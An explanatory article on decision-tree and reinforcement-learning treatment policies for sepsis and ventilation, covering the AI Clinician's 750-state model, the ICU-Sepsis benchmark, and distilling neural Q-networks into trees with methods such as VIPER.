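# Decision-tree treatment policies for sepsis and intensive care learned from patient records

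## Intensive-care decisions, learned policies and decision trees

A learned treatment policy is a rule, computed from the records of past patients, that gives a treatment for each condition a patient may be in. In intensive care, researchers have computed such rules for dosing fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis and for setting mechanical ventilators. The best-known system is the AI Clinician, a sepsis-dosing policy that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Many learned policies are neural networks, and nobody can follow their steps from patient to dose. Some researchers have instead used decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions that end in a dose. A clinician can read a small tree in a minute, but it is much harder to determine whether following it would help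 patients.

### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international treatment guideline, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) put the toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The usual clinical criteria come from a 2016 consensus called Sepsis-3. According to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, they require a suspected or documented infection and an acute rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which measures organ dysfunction. The cardiovascular part of that score depends on the dose of drugs used to support blood pressure. *Sepsis Definitions* lists the Sepsis-3 criteria for septic shock, a more dangerous subset of sepsis. After adequate fluid, the patient still needs drugs to keep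 mean arterial pressure (MAP) at 65 mmHg or above and has a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L.

Learned policies often use mean arterial pressure (MAP) and lactate. MAP is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Prescott and colleagues write that below roughly 60 mmHg, blood flow to the organs falls as MAP falls. Lactate is a by-product of metabolism, normally around 1 mmol/L, that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. It also rises for other reasons, including stress hormones, so Pontes, Estenssoro and Machado (2026), in *Five things the intensivist cannot forget in the management of septic shock*, treat a high value as a validated but nonspecific warning sign.

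In early sepsis the blood vessels widen and leak, and too little blood returns to the heart. Intravenous fluid refills the circulation. Up to a point, a fuller heart pumps more with each beat; past that point, extra fluid raises the pressure in the heart and adds almost no flow. According to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues, 2026), only about half of unstable patients respond to fluid with a useful rise in the heart's output. Too little fluid leaves organs short of blood, while excess fluid seeps into the tissues and impairs the lungs and kidneys. Prescott and colleagues cite an observational study of 612 American hospitals in which patients who received about 4 litres died less often than those who received 1.6 or 6.1. Doctors chose those volumes for each patient, so the difference in deaths may partly reflect the patients' conditions.

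Vasopressors, chiefly norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by constricting the vessels. Too low a dose leaves the organs short of blood, while too high a dose can disturb the heart's rhythm and cut off blood to the limbs and gut. In one trial that Prescott and colleagues describe, doctors aimed for a MAP of either 80–85 or 65–70 mmHg. Mortality did not differ, but atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, was more common with the higher target. Very high doses are associated with very poor survival. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* cites a study in which 17% of patients on such doses survived, but cautions that the dose may be a sign of how sick they were rather than the cause of death. This ambiguity also affects any dosing policy learned from patient records.

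Fluids and vasopressors partly substitute for each other, and randomised trials have not shown that favouring either is clearly better. In ARISE FLUIDS, which De Pascale and colleagues review, one group received over a litre less fluid in the first day and started vasopressors earlier. That group had less fluid on the lungs, but both groups spent similar numbers of days alive and out of hospital. Trials like this compare the average effects of whole strategies, so a doctor cannot tell from them what a particular patient needs at hour eight. Researchers hope to learn this from patient records.

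### Three ventilator settings

Many of these patients also need a ventilator, and three of its settings matter here. Tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure the machine maintains at the end of exhalation. The third setting is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient inhales.

Each of these settings can injure the patient. Costa, Sakho and colleagues (2025), in *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury*, describe how large breaths overstretch the air sacs, while too little PEEP lets them collapse and reopen with every breath. Too much PEEP also overstretches them and can hinder the circulation. Too much oxygen damages lung tissue chemically, and too little deprives the rest of the body. Trial evidence on tidal volume is strong. The ARDSNet trial assigned 861 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammatory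 lung failure, to 12 or 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight. Mortality was 39.8% in the 12 mL group and 31% in the 6 mL group. However, *Acute lung injury* points out that such trials compared extremes and left the range from 7 to 11 mL per kilogram untested. The best oxygen target is still an open question, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, an online list of the 2026 recommendations, accept either a lower or a higher one. Researchers have learned policies for these settings too. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes one called EZ-Vent, whose developers used more than 26,000 ventilated cases.

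### One patient, three decisions

Researchers divide a patient's stay into intervals, often four hours long, and treat each interval as one decision so that a computer can optimise the care. The example below uses an invented patient with pneumonia and septic shock.

| Hour | State | Action over the next four hours | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MAP 58, lactate 4.0 | 1,000 mL fluid, norepinephrine at a medium dose | 0 |
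| 4 | MAP 67, lactate 3.0 | 500 mL fluid, norepinephrine at a low dose | 0 |
| 8 | MAP 72, lactate 1.8 | no fluid, no norepinephrine | +100 (survives) |

The state is the description of the patient at the time of the decision, and the action is the treatment. The table uses only two numbers for the state, to stay short, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used 47 features in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each (no dose, plus four quartiles of the doses doctors had given), which makes 25 possible actions.

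The reward is a number that scores the result. In the table it follows Gottesman and colleagues and is zero until the last interval, then +100 for survival or −100 for death. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, also gave points for improvement before the last interval. In their formula, a fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L adds about 1.5 points, a two-point fall in SOFA adds 0.25, and survival adds 15. People choose these weights, and different weights can produce a different policy.

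A policy gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The doctors in the records had one as well, the behaviour policy, although nobody wrote it down. The value of a policy is the total reward to expect under it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, in which a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

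With γ = 0.95, the patient in the table contributes 0.95² × 100, or about 90. If 80 of every 100 such patients survived three intervals of care under one policy and 70 under another, the policies' values would be 0.95² × (80 − 20) ≈ 54 and 0.95² × (70 − 30) ≈ 36.

A learning algorithm finds good actions by working backwards. It scores an action by the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best action available in the state that follows:

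Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

If the best action in a patient's state at hour 8 has an expected reward of 60, an action at hour 4 that reliably leads to that state scores 0.95 × 60 = 57. The learned policy picks the highest-scoring action in each state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It makes the strong assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At hour 4, the patient's MAP is 67 with norepinephrine running. If the state holds only MAP and lactate, the model cannot distinguish this patient from one whose MAP is 67 with no drug. Levine and colleagues suggest that a partially observed MDP, in which measurements are only clues to the patient's true condition, may suit medicine better.

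### Why the learning relies on past records

Reinforcement learning methods learn policies from rewards, usually by trying an action, observing the result and adjusting. With patients, this would mean giving doses to find out whether they are harmful. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past decisions without trying new actions on patients.

In offline reinforcement learning, the consequences of actions that nobody took in a given state are unknown, and there is no way to test a guess about them, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Training a model to predict what the doctors did, which is called behaviour cloning, avoids this problem. But offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the doctors, which requires choosing different actions from theirs in at least some states.

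Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data contained no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm scored minimal treatment above the treatments with known bad outcomes. Raghu and colleagues also saw their policy diverge from the doctors' at SOFA scores above 15, where they had little data, and cautioned against relying on it there.

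Errors also accumulate, because a policy that doses differently from the doctors moves patients into states the records barely cover, where it is more likely to err again. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the expected number of mistakes for a policy trained to copy decisions, even perfect ones. With an error rate ε over H decisions, the bound grows with H²ε, but it would grow with Hε if the policy could collect new data as it learned. For 20 decisions and a 1% error rate, H²ε is 4 and Hε is 0.2.

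Researchers estimate a finished policy's value from the same kind of records because they cannot simply try it on patients and count survivors. They usually give more weight to past patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's recommendations. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 health-care studies from 2016 to 2026. Three included a prospective trial in people, two used a simulated environment, and 45 relied on historical data alone.

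### A tree with three leaves

The following tree is invented. Its doses are for illustration and not for use.

```
Is MAP below 65 mmHg?
├── yes: 500 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.10 µg/kg/min
└── no:  Is lactate above 2 mmol/L?
         ├── yes: 500 mL fluid, no norepinephrine
         └── no:  no fluid, no norepinephrine
```

If mean arterial pressure is below 65, the tree's policy is to give 500 mL of fluid over the next four hours and run norepinephrine at 0.10. Otherwise, treatment depends on lactate. Patients with lactate above 2 get 500 mL of fluid and no norepinephrine, and those with lactate of 2 or less get neither.

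Each question is a split, and each end point is a leaf. All patients who reach the same leaf get the same recommendation. Depth is the largest number of questions on any path from the top to a leaf, which is two here. A tree of depth d with yes-or-no splits has at most 2^d leaves, so depth 3 allows 8 and depth 10 allows 1,024. A clinician could still trace one patient through the deeper tree by answering at most ten questions, but could hardly keep the whole policy in mind.

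A rule list is a sequence of if–then rules in which the first rule that fits a patient determines the treatment. The invented tree converts directly into one: if MAP is below 65, do this; else if lactate is above 2, do that; else do nothing. The conversion is easy because each split has at least one branch that ends in a leaf. If the low-pressure branch also split on lactate, the list would need compound conditions such as "MAP below 65 and lactate above 2". Readers must also keep the earlier rules in mind, since the fourth rule, for example, applies only to patients who fit none of the first three.

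At hour 0, the invented patient's MAP is 58 and the tree recommends fluid and norepinephrine. At hour 4, the MAP is 67 and lactate is 3.0, and the tree recommends stopping the norepinephrine, which may be the only reason the pressure is 67. An intensivist would probably spot this fault at once because the rule is written out in the tree, but the same fault in a neural network could go unnoticed for a long time.

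### Readable, faithful, beneficial

Finding the fault did not remove it. A policy is readable if a person can follow how it gets from patient to treatment. It is faithful if it reproduces the decisions of the more complex model it is meant to copy. It is beneficial if patients treated according to it do better than they otherwise would. None of these properties implies another, though people often confuse them.

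A policy can be easy to read without benefiting patients. In the ARDSNet trial, "12 mL per kilogram" and "6 mL per kilogram" were equally easy to read, and it took 861 patients to show which rule to prefer. In sepsis, SSSP-2 tested a resuscitation protocol that staff could read and carry out. Patients on the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours, against 2.0 under usual care, and Prescott and colleagues count the trial among those that suggest harm from fluid in low-resource settings. Conversely, a network that nobody can read could still give good doses.

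Faithfulness measures how closely a tree matches the model it copies, not how well patients do. A tree that perfectly copied the policies Gottesman and colleagues describe would recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Faithfulness can also conflict with readability. A tree with thousands of leaves might match a network almost everywhere but be unreadable, while a readable three-leaf tree can recommend at most three actions and so will often differ from a network that uses all 25. Some trees do not copy a network at all. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits a tree to doctors' choices and builds the policy from the most frequent ones. It reports that such policies can outperform current practice in sepsis, but that is an estimate from patient records and no trial has tested it.

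Raghu and colleagues call their neural-network policies "interpretable" because the overall pattern of doses made clinical sense, with few vasopressors given to patients who were not severely ill. Looking at that pattern is a reasonable check on a policy, but it does not show a doctor why the network chose a given dose for a given patient. Raghu and colleagues also warn that their estimates of the policy's value may not be reliable.

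## How the AI Clinician turned patient records into 750 states

The AI Clinician is essentially a table with 750 rows. Each row describes a kind of patient and gives a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues built the table from intensive-care records at one Boston hospital and tested it on records from 128 other intensive-care units. Other researchers have since reused much of their procedure.

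### From charts to four-hour records

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues selected adults who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They inferred a suspected infection from doctors' orders for antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. The culture had to follow the antibiotics within 24 hours, or the antibiotics had to follow the culture within 72 hours. The earlier order marked the onset of sepsis. The criteria also require a two-point rise in SOFA, and they assumed that everyone had started from zero, so someone with long-standing kidney disease could qualify without any new organ damage.

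The researchers left out patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment. When doctors stop a vasopressor because further care is futile, the patient soon dies, and a learning algorithm would wrongly treat the stop as an attempt to save the patient's life. They assumed withdrawal if a patient had received vasopressors, was off them at the end of the data window and died within 24 hours. After all exclusions, 17,083 admissions remained, and 18.9% of these patients died within 90 days.

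For each admission, the data ran from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, divided into at most 18 four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatments given so far. If a step held several measurements of a variable, the researchers averaged them, as with heart rate, or added them up, as with urine output. The average may therefore hide a sharp drop in blood pressure that recovers within four hours. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

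Many values were missing. The researchers carried the last measurement forward for a limited time that depended on the variable, then filled the remaining gaps with estimates from the most similar records. So a lactate value in the finished table may be a fresh measurement, an old one or an estimate.

### Grouping records with k-means

Hardly any two records share the same 48 numbers, so there is almost never an exact precedent for a patient. To count what usually followed a treatment, the researchers first had to group similar records. They used k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with k provisional centres, or centroids. Each record joins its nearest centroid, each centroid moves to the average of the records that joined it, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the records and their centroids:

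Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

Here xᵢ is a record and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centroid of its cluster. The result depends on the centroids' starting positions and is usually good but not the best possible. Because the variables have different units, the researchers first rescaled most of them so that one standard deviation counted the same for each. A new patient belongs to the state with the nearest centroid.

k-means groups patients whose measurements are similar overall, and such patients may still need different treatment. In the following invented example there are only four variables and two centroids.

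| | MAP (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Heart rate | Net fluid gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60 | 3.0 | 110 | 1 L |
| Patient B | 60 | 3.0 | 110 | 7 L |
| Centroid 1 | 60 | 3.0 | 110 | 4 L |
| Centroid 2 | 80 | 1.5 | 80 | 1 L |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 3 L |

Patient A's squared distance is 1 from centroid 1 and 4 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 9 from centroid 2. Patient B's squared distances are 1 and 13. Both patients therefore join cluster 1 and get the same recommendation, although A may need fluid and B, who is carrying seven extra litres, probably does not.

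Putting patients A and B in the same cluster also distorts what the algorithm learns. Suppose the cluster holds 100 past patients like A and 100 like B, and that doctors could tell the two groups apart.

| | Survived with fluid | Survived without fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Patients like A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Patients like B | 4 of 10 (40%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Whole cluster | 76 of 100 (76%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

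The algorithm uses only the bottom row, so it recommends fluid for everyone and predicts 76% survival. If fluid has the effects shown in the upper rows, giving it to everyone would save 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 60% overall, compared with the 68% the doctors saved.

With 750 centroids the clusters are much tighter, but with 48 variables any single important one has less influence on which cluster a record joins. The squared distance between two randomly chosen records averages 2 on each standardised variable, or about 96 across all 48. The six-litre difference between A and B adds only 4 to their squared distance.

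In *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation*, Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024) report a related problem with ventilator settings. In their experience, k-means states "perform poorly" because the clusters tend to be equally far apart. If so, the distance between two clusters is a poor measure of how similar their patients are. They give no figures for this observation, and went on to learn a decision tree.

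### Twenty-five actions and one reward

The AI Clinician uses the same kind of 25-action grid as Gottesman and colleagues, with these cut-offs between the dose quartiles:

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | above 530 | above 0.45 |

Fluid is measured as the total volume given in the step, and vasopressor as the highest rate in the step, with other drugs converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. When the policy picks a level, the recommended dose is the median dose in that level. The 500 mL and 0.10 µg/kg/min in the three-leaf tree above would be fluid level 4 and vasopressor level 3.

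These levels follow the doctors' habits and are clinically uneven. Doses of 40 and 60 mL hardly differ for an adult but fall into different levels, while 600 mL and 3 litres share a level. The 25 actions exclude antibiotics, ventilation and all other treatments, because including them would have required far more data.

The reward is again +100 or −100 at the end of the record, here for survival or death within 90 days, with a discount factor of 0.99. In their 2019 follow-up, Komorowski and colleagues defended this choice by citing trials in which improvements in short-term measures, such as blood pressure or urine output, were accompanied by worse survival. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, agree that a survival reward is harder to get wrong than one built from clinical scores. But it makes learning less efficient, because a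 single reward at the end must reflect up to 18 decisions.

### Counting transitions and solving the model

The next step was to estimate where each action leads. If C(s, a, s′) is the number of times that patients in state s received action a and moved to state s′, the estimated probability of that move is

T(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

where C(s, a) is the number of times that doctors took action a in state s. Komorowski and colleagues dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among things doctors had done with some regularity.

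They then computed a policy by policy iteration. It starts with a random policy π and works out the value of every state under it from the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s′) + γ V^π(s′)]

This is the same backward scoring as before, averaged over the actions the policy takes and the states they lead to. The algorithm then switches each state to its highest-scoring action, recomputes the values and repeats until no action changes. Suppose doctors took an action 20 times in some state, and 12 patients moved to a state worth 80 and 8 to a state worth 20. The action's score is 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), or about 55. The finished policy is optimal for the model built from such counts, but not necessarily for patients.

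The researchers ran the procedure 500 times, each time on a different random 80% of the admissions and with a new clustering. They estimated each policy's value on the remaining 20% and kept the policy whose estimate had the highest lower confidence bound.

### The claims of 2018

The final test used 79,073 sepsis admissions from Philips's eICU Research Institute database. The database did not record 90-day survival, so Komorowski and colleagues used death in hospital instead. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The researchers concluded that the system's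 choices were on average reliably better than the doctors' and could improve outcomes, and they called for prospective trials.

The two values are easier to judge as survival rates. A patient who survives after 14 steps, about the average length in the training data, contributes 0.99¹³ × 100, or about 88. On that scale, 56.9 means roughly 82% survival, close to the 83.6% of test patients who left hospital alive. The AI Clinician's 84.5 means roughly 98%. Better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, so there is good reason to examine the estimate closely.

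In a reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page provides the code for building the 500 models, but only a subset of the test database is public, so outsiders can rebuild the policy more easily than they can repeat its main test.

### Why the table is not readable

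Unlike a neural network's reasoning, the AI Clinician's policy can be read from a table that lists each state's centroid and dose. But the centroids alone contain 36,000 numbers (750 states × 48 variables), and placing a patient in a state means computing the distance to all 750 centroids. The patient gets the dose for the closest centroid, based on all the variables together. A single measurement need not be decisive, and a doctor cannot easily tell what change in the patient would change the dose.

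Komorowski and colleagues called the decisions clinically interpretable. They had trained a second model to predict when the policy would give each drug, and that model relied mainly on sensible clinical variables. In 2019 they agreed that this analysis does not explain a recommendation for an individual patient.

A decision tree over the same 48 variables would group patients by thresholds instead of distances. Each group would have a short description, such as "MAP below 65 and net fluid above 4 litres", so a doctor could see which thresholds a patient had crossed. A tree-building algorithm can also use the outcome or the treatment to choose its splits, whereas k-means ignores both. In the invented cluster, it might well split on fluid gained, because fluid helps patients on one side of the split and harms those on the other.

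The tree would need to be small, because one with 750 leaves would be nearly as hard to understand as the table. But with fewer leaves, more patients share each recommendation, so patients with different needs may again be grouped together. A tree learned from the same records would also reflect the same gaps, rewards and treatment habits.

### How many states?

More states make each group more uniform but leave fewer patients in it. Komorowski and colleagues used two statistical criteria that weigh fit against complexity, and avoided going above 1,000 states because many would have been nearly empty. Researchers have chosen quite different numbers of states, none of which corresponds to a known number of patient types. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used 1,250 clusters for sepsis, while *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies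 in sepsis* (2021) used 200. *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care* (2021) used 400 for a different decision, when to send a patient to an ordinary ward.

Even 750 states spread the data thinly. With 25 actions, there are 18,750 combinations of state and action. The 13,666 training admissions, at about 14 steps each, provide an average of around ten records per combination. Doctors mostly choose a few usual actions, so many combinations have far fewer. Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2019, as reassurance, that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors had taken it at most 5% of the time, which is no more than about 13 records in a state of average size.

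Small counts can mislead the algorithm because it chooses the action with the best recorded outcomes. Suppose that ten actions in a state are equally good, that 80% of patients survive under each, and that the records include five patients per action. The chance that all five patients survive is 0.8⁵, or 33%, for any one action, and 98% for at least one of the ten. The algorithm will almost certainly choose an action with a perfect record, though it is no better than the others. With 20 patients per action, the chance that at least one has a perfect record falls to 11%.

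The clusters are unstable too. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from 100 k-means clusters, then repeated this four times with different starting centroids. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, give or take 5 points. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. The patients and the learning algorithm were the same throughout, so a patient's recommended dose depended heavily on an arbitrary starting point. The AI Clinician's developers kept the best of 500 models, which gave them a single policy but did not make its individual recommendations less arbitrary.

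### Snapshots without trends

Each state describes a single four-hour step, so a patient whose MAP has risen from 50 to 65 can be assigned the same state as one whose MAP has fallen from 80 to 65, although a doctor would treat them differently. Some history is included through variables such as the fluid received so far. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether predicting the response to a vasopressor requires knowing the last dose, the total dose or every dose.

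Komorowski and colleagues checked whether their states were memoryless, as an MDP requires. If the chance of remaining in a memoryless state for one more step is p, the chance of remaining for n more steps is pⁿ. They found that the time patients spent in nearly every state fitted this pattern. According to Riachi and colleagues, the check used random walks simulated from the learned transition probabilities. If so, the states would pass automatically, because the simulation is itself memoryless. Even with real patients, the check would not show whether their next state depends on the states they were in before, because it only measures how long they stay in each one.

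In a broader check in the 2019 follow-up, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The model therefore reproduces the average result of the treatment in the records it was built from. Its predictions for a different policy could still be wrong. In the invented cluster, the model matches the doctors' 68% exactly but gets the new policy's survival badly wrong.

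Later researchers have added history in several ways. The 200-state policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* uses clusters that include the past 12 hours of treatment. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2020) compares methods that compress a patient's whole sequence of measurements into a state. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) follows the AI Clinician's data preparation but uses a window of six steps, and continuous doses instead of the 25 levels. These states carry more information, but most would be harder for a clinician to read than a centroid.

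### ICU-Sepsis, a public version of the model

Small differences in data preparation have left researchers with slightly different versions of the sepsis problem. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) notes that the same code gives slightly different statistics on two releases of MIMIC-III. Because of such differences, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, published a fixed version that anyone can download without applying for access to patient data. It has 716 states, including three that mark the end of a stay, and the same 25-action format. A policy earns 1 point if a simulated patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, without discounting, so its value is its survival rate.

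They raised the minimum count for an action from 5 to 20, a change that bears directly on the AI Clinician, and compared the result with an otherwise identical model that kept the minimum at 5.

| | Minimum count 5 | Minimum count 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, doctors' policy | 77% | 78% |
| Survival, random actions | 74% | 78% |
| Survival, optimal policy | 96% | 88% |
| Average steps, optimal policy | 24.8 | 11.0 |

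In the records, 77% of patients survived and the average stay was about 13 steps. Choudhary and colleagues consider 96% survival unreasonably high and suspect that the optimal policy exploits rare actions that happened to turn out well. When they blocked actions at random, the results varied more in the model with the lower threshold, which supports their suspicion. They did not re-run the AI Clinician, whose published value came from a different kind of estimate, but its policy was the optimal solution of a model with the same low threshold.

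Even with the higher threshold, the model does not represent care accurately. In it, random actions do as well as the doctors' policy. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the exclusion of rare treatments, which leaves only reasonable ones to choose from, but mixed clusters could produce the same result. In the invented cluster, doctors gave fluid to exactly half of the patients, so their policy is identical to a coin toss in the model and both get an estimated survival of 68%, although a real coin toss would have saved 60%.

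Choudhary and colleagues also built 30 versions from different random starts and found no significant differences in their properties. This is compatible with the instability that Gottesman and colleagues found, because overall survival can stay the same while the recommendations for individual patients change.

The ICU-Sepsis benchmark is still in use. For example, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies formal verification to policies trained on it. A newer alternative, *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), adds antibiotics and ventilation to the recorded treatments. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using ICU-Sepsis to draw conclusions about treating real patients, partly because its policies depend only on the current state. The policies can therefore change the vasopressor dose abruptly from one step to the next, which can cause dangerously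 high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm in a real patient.

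## Copying a neural treatment policy into a decision tree

A neural network can score each dose directly from a patient's measurements, without first sorting patients into clusters, so two patients who differ only in the fluid they have gained can get different recommendations. Raghu and colleagues trained networks of this kind on sepsis records in 2017. But such a network replaces the AI Clinician's table with thousands of numerical weights, which no clinician can follow. Distillation is meant to make the policy readable again by training a simple model, here a decision tree, to copy the network's decisions.

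### From records to tree

The work begins with a Q-network, which estimates the score Q(s, a) from earlier in place of a table. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, an analysis of a sepsis Q-network, gives the usual training loss:

L(θ) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ′) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

Here θ is the network's weights, and θ′ is a second set of weights, typically an older copy, used to compute the target. If the target, r + γ max Q, is 57 and the network currently gives 50, the squared error is 49 and training pushes the score up. The AI Clinician could choose only among actions with enough recorded cases, but a plain Q-network scores all 25 actions in every state, including doses that no doctor gave to a comparable patient.

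The researchers then run every recorded state through the finished network and label each one with the action the network scores highest. The AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions, at about 14 steps each, would yield roughly 240,000 labelled states. These labels replace the doctors' doses and the patients' outcomes, so the tree-building algorithm has no information about who survived and cannot correct the network's mistakes.

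The usual algorithm for fitting the tree is CART. It tries every variable and threshold and keeps the split that leaves the labels on each side most uniform, then repeats this within each side until it reaches a depth limit. A common measure of how mixed the labels are is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each label. In an invented example, the network labels 600 of 1,000 states "no vasopressor" and 400 "norepinephrine", which gives a mixture of 0.48. If a split at MAP 65 puts 330 norepinephrine and 20 no-vasopressor states on the low side, and 70 and 580 on the high side, the average mixture falls to 0.16. Each leaf recommends its most common label, so a tree with this single split matches the network in 910 of the 1,000 states.

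That share, measured on states the algorithm did not train on, is the tree's fidelity:

Fidelity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[tree(sᵢ) = network(sᵢ)]

With hospital records, the test states should come from different patients, because consecutive four-hour steps of one stay are often nearly identical.

A deeper tree can copy more of the neural policy, but it soon becomes too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which uses the same formula, copies neural controllers for groups of communicating agents into trees with about 1,800 splits at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves did about as well as the networks they copied in most simulated tasks, but much worse at controlling two simulated running and walking bodies.

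### What the tree should copy

The network provides more than a best action. In a given state, for example, it might score dose A at 57.0, dose B at 56.8 and dose C at 20. Researchers have to decide how much of this information the tree should reproduce. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) compared three objectives for copying game-playing networks into other networks.

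The simplest objective trains the student model to copy the network's preferred action, a_best, by minimising −Σ log P(a_best | s), where P is the probability the student gives that action in state s. For a tree with one action per leaf, this amounts to counting the states where the tree and the network choose different actions. If the network prefers A, the tree is penalised as much for choosing B as for choosing C, even though the network rates A and B almost equally. Rusu and colleagues caution that if the teacher network is not optimal, this objective could amplify the noise in its learning.

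Another objective copies probabilities. It converts the scores with a softmax,

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

and minimises the divergence Σ p ln(p/p_student). With the temperature τ at 1, the three doses get probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and almost 0, so the near-tie survives. With τ at 0.1, A gets 0.88. The right temperature depends on the scale of the rewards.

The last objective trains the student to copy the teacher's scores by minimising Σ(Q − Q_student)². The regression tree stores an average score for each dose in each leaf and recommends the dose with the highest average. Small errors can reverse the choice. A leaf with scores of 56.8, 57.0 and 20 has a squared error of 0.08 but picks B instead of the teacher's A, while a leaf with scores of 50, 49 and 20 has an error of about 110 and still picks A. In the game Breakout, students trained on raw scores reached 34%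 of the teacher's result, compared with 78% for those trained on the best action and 95% for those trained on probabilities. Probabilities also worked best in the other three games, but the ranking may not carry over to small trees and hospital records.

### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

Counting mismatches between the tree and the network ignores how much each mismatch matters. For example, a leaf might contain 100 states, with the network scoring dose A 0.2 points above dose B in 60 of them and B 30 points above A in the other 40. Recommending A gives a fidelity of 60% but loses an average of 12 points per state, while recommending B lowers fidelity to 40% but loses an average of only 0.12 points. If the scores are right, B is a far better recommendation despite its lower fidelity.

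Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built this idea into VIPER, from which many later methods for distilling trees descend. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the network's own choice and the worst action available. It then draws training states in proportion to their weights and fits an ordinary CART tree. In the leaf above, if A and B are the only actions, the 40 states that need B carry 1,200 units of weight and the other 60 carry 12, so the tree recommends B.

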